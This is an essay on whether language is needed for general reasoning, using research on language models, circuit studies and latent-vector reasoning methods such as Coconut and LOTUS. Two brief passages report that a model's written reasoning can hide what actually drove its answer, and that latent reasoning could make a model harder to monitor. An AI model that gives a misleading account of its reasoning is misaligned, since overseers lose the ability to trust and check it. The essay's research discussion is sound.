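In his chapter *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs*, drafted in 2024, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild makes the fullest case that AI is evidence that language plays a large role in general reasoning. By general reasoning he means drawing sensible conclusions about many kinds of thing, such as physical causes, numbers and other people's goals, and combining them. For example, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. Although nobody had built a theory of tables into it, ChatGPT answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off.

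*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* says that models do better at many tasks if they write to themselves before answering, which the paper compares to inner speech. This improvement requires no extra pictures or physical experience.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Blank and colleagues warn against assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking. They distinguish formal competence (getting the words and grammar right) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning and knowledge). GPT-2, an early model, wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense. Its successor GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones.

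These examples show that a system can be fluent without reasoning well, but not that text can't teach reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues accept that people put so much of their thinking into words that a model can learn a good deal of it from text. The failures they describe are also out of date. Kean and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that language-only models can struggle with formal reasoning, and that they do much better when a model translates the problem into logical formulas and a separate program solves it. But most of the evidence they cite for the struggles is from 2023 to 2025. In 2026, AI systems proved major open theorems, so weakness at formal reasoning is no longer a good argument against learning from text. A program that checks proofs may help such a system by rejecting bad steps, but it doesn't come up with the good ones.

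A better objection is that the strongest systems learned from more than text. They were also trained by practicing on problems, with feedback on which answers were right, which is different from predicting what people wrote. So the theorems don't show that predicting text is enough on its own.

Models may also learn some subjects better than others from text. *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues, includes several results of this kind from a 2025 symposium. Anna Ivanova reported that models had consistent gaps in their physical and spatial knowledge, though they had learned a surprising amount about social concepts. Sean Trott described a 2023 study in which a model trained on text was somewhat sensitive to what characters in a story falsely believed, but less so than most of the people tested. Newer models may well do better. Trott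 also worried that a task that measures understanding of beliefs in people may measure something else in a machine, and this concern applies to newer models too.

### Do models keep language and thought apart?

In the human brain, the areas that process language do little during many kinds of reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models that use language as people do may need a similar division. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such a division in five models. They gave each model ten tasks, five formal and five functional, and found the "circuit" for each, the smallest part of the model that can do the task when the rest is disrupted.

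Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as one would expect if language and thought were separate. But circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with each other, so the models had no single language area like the one in the brain. Hanna and colleagues did find some sign of a division when they tested how well one task's circuit could do another task. Circuits for formal tasks did better at other formal tasks than at functional ones.

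A model may use different circuits to make a verb agree with its subject and to diagnose a patient, but it learned to do both from text. So even completely separate circuits for language and reasoning wouldn't show that a model could have learned to reason without language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) likewise argues that separate mechanisms in a human adult don't imply that language and thought developed separately.

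### Could a system learn to reason without text?

Rothschild thinks language makes general reasoning much easier to learn because it leaves out so much detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits. A low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million, most of which record details like the colour of the pavement. Unlike a system that predicts video, one that predicts text doesn't have to handle all these details and can focus on what people care about. Language also covers many subjects, unlike chess notation, which is compact but describes only chess.

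He therefore claims that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across subjects. He says he would be proved wrong if a system with no language training could continue videos in ways that show a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's goals, or if a system could learn new video games as fast as people do. When he wrote the chapter, game-playing systems needed far more practice than people. In a note from May 2026, he says that newer "world models", such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, would now need to be discussed but wouldn't change his basic argument.

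*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* similarly predicts that systems trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with relational reasoning, a sophisticated understanding of minds, and learning many skills unrelated to survival. Researchers could test this by training some networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then giving both groups nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks.

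That comparison would be much more informative than the history of AI so far. Developers have had an enormous supply of text and strong commercial reasons to use it, so the success of text-trained systems doesn't show that other approaches can't work. Some crows and baboons have also passed relational matching tests without symbols, which suggests that some learners may be able to match relations without language.

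It would be hard to make the comparison fair. Text is compact, but it also records people's thinking, including explanations, arguments and corrected mistakes, while ordinary video mostly records what things look like. If the text-trained networks did better, it might be because they had learned from billions of examples of reasoning, not because the examples were in words. A fairer comparison would train the other networks on an equally large record of people solving problems silently, with tools, drawings and gestures.

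Rothschild himself points out that language models receive their abstractions ready-made. People had already developed the concepts before the models learned them, so we also can't learn from the models whether a community needs language to develop its concepts.

### Do the models reason in words?

A model that writes out its reasoning steps uses words to carry results from one step to the next. But it computes each word using vectors, which are long lists of numbers inside the network. Researchers have tried skipping the words and feeding the vectors directly back into the model.

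In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to reason using vectors in place of written steps. One reason they give for trying this is the finding that the brain's language areas are mostly quiet during reasoning. Their method, Coconut, starts with ordinary written solutions, and each stage of training replaces another written step with vectors until none are left. The training scores only the text that comes after the vectors, so the model can put anything useful in them.

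The tests were school maths problems and logic puzzles. The puzzles use made-up facts, such as "Alex is a grimpus" and "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of facts that leads to the answer.

| How the model reached its answer | Maths problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Vectors, after gradual training on written steps | 34.1% | 97.0% |
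| Vectors, without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| No steps of any kind, after the gradual training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| No steps of any kind, trained only on answers | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues say the model succeeded on the puzzles because a vector can keep several options open. In one puzzle, Alex belonged to four categories. After the first vector, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, at 33%. After the second, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" and not from "lempus". A model that had already written "Alex is a lempus" would have had trouble switching to "grimpus". *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise says that choosing a word commits a model to one path, which helps it compute exactly but makes an early mistake hard to correct.

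The table suggests that this explanation accounts for at most a small part of the improvement. After the gradual training, the model solved 95.5% of the puzzles with no vectors and no written steps, so most of the improvement came from the training. The vectors did help on the maths problems, but written steps helped more.

The more interesting result for the debate about language is that, without the gradual training, reasoning in vectors was no better than answering straight away. In this experiment, the model needed written steps to learn to reason but could later do without them, much as S.A. could do arithmetic after losing his grammar. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) suggests that training without words is difficult partly because nobody can write out the right vectors for a model to imitate, as people can with good reasoning in words.

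### Newer models that think in vectors

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and vector methods have often done worse in larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that no earlier method had matched written steps on maths in models with more than a billion adjustable numbers. The paper's method, LOTUS, came within one percentage point of written steps in a model with three billion. It runs a block of vectors through the network several times, refining them all at once, and completes the reasoning stage 2.5 to 6.9 times as fast as written steps.

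LOTUS works out its answers without turning its vectors into words, but it is trained to make each vector match a particular word in a written solution. When Fan and colleagues translated the vectors into words, they recovered most of the written steps, along with valid alternative steps that weren't in the training solutions. The vectors therefore kept much of what the written steps express.

Models can also combine reasoning in words with reasoning in vectors. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a model that both wrote out steps and ran its internal computation twice improved by more than the sum of the gains from each alone. The largest systems may also use this approach. Hashim describes a press report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

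### Do the written steps show how the model got its answer?

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers depend on their reasoning steps by replacing those steps with ones the models had produced for a different question. With written steps, accuracy fell from 63% to 43% for Llama 3 8B and by 38 to 50 points for three other models. Accuracy hardly changed for any of the four when the steps were Coconut's vectors.

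The models therefore relied on what they had written. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors, by contrast, are placeholders that do no real reasoning, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They trained the models to use vectors on logic puzzles, then ran the swap on general exam questions, where the vectors may have been of no use.

Even when a model relies on its written steps, they may leave out something that affected its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Miles Turpin and others showing that a model's internal reasoning can differ from the reasoning it writes down. A model might favour an answer because of its position in a list, then write a sensible argument that never mentions the position. Writing out steps doesn't always help, either, and at the 2025 symposium Thomas Griffiths described tasks on which models did worse when they did so.

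Words are evidently a useful medium for these systems, but not the only possible one. However, the maths problems and logic puzzles don't require a model to examine its own reasons, which is the kind of thinking that Bermúdez says needs sentences. To test that more directly, researchers could let a model draw several conclusions in vectors, then tell it that one of its sources was out of date and check whether it dropped only the conclusions that depended on that source.

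### From models to people

If a model learns to reason from text, then it is possible for a system to learn to reason that way. This doesn't show that people do, just as someone learning their way around Paris entirely from maps doesn't show that Parisians learned the city that way. To conclude that people learn to reason from language, we need the further premise that they depend on language for the same things the model does.

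That premise is doubtful because a model begins with almost nothing but text, while a child can see, touch things and watch people, and probably has some inborn grasp of objects and agents. Rothschild accepts all this and says only that the models make it more plausible that language plays a large role in reasoning. Likewise, a model that reasons in vectors doesn't show that people can reason without words, and aphasia provides much better evidence for that.

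Models are also usually trained on far more language than any child hears. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. Mahowald and colleagues report that the best entry in 2023 did impressively well on a test of grammar. If models trained on this much language also learned to reason about many subjects, it would be more plausible that children could learn general reasoning from what they hear. Children would probably need something besides language to learn to reason if the models learned only grammar.
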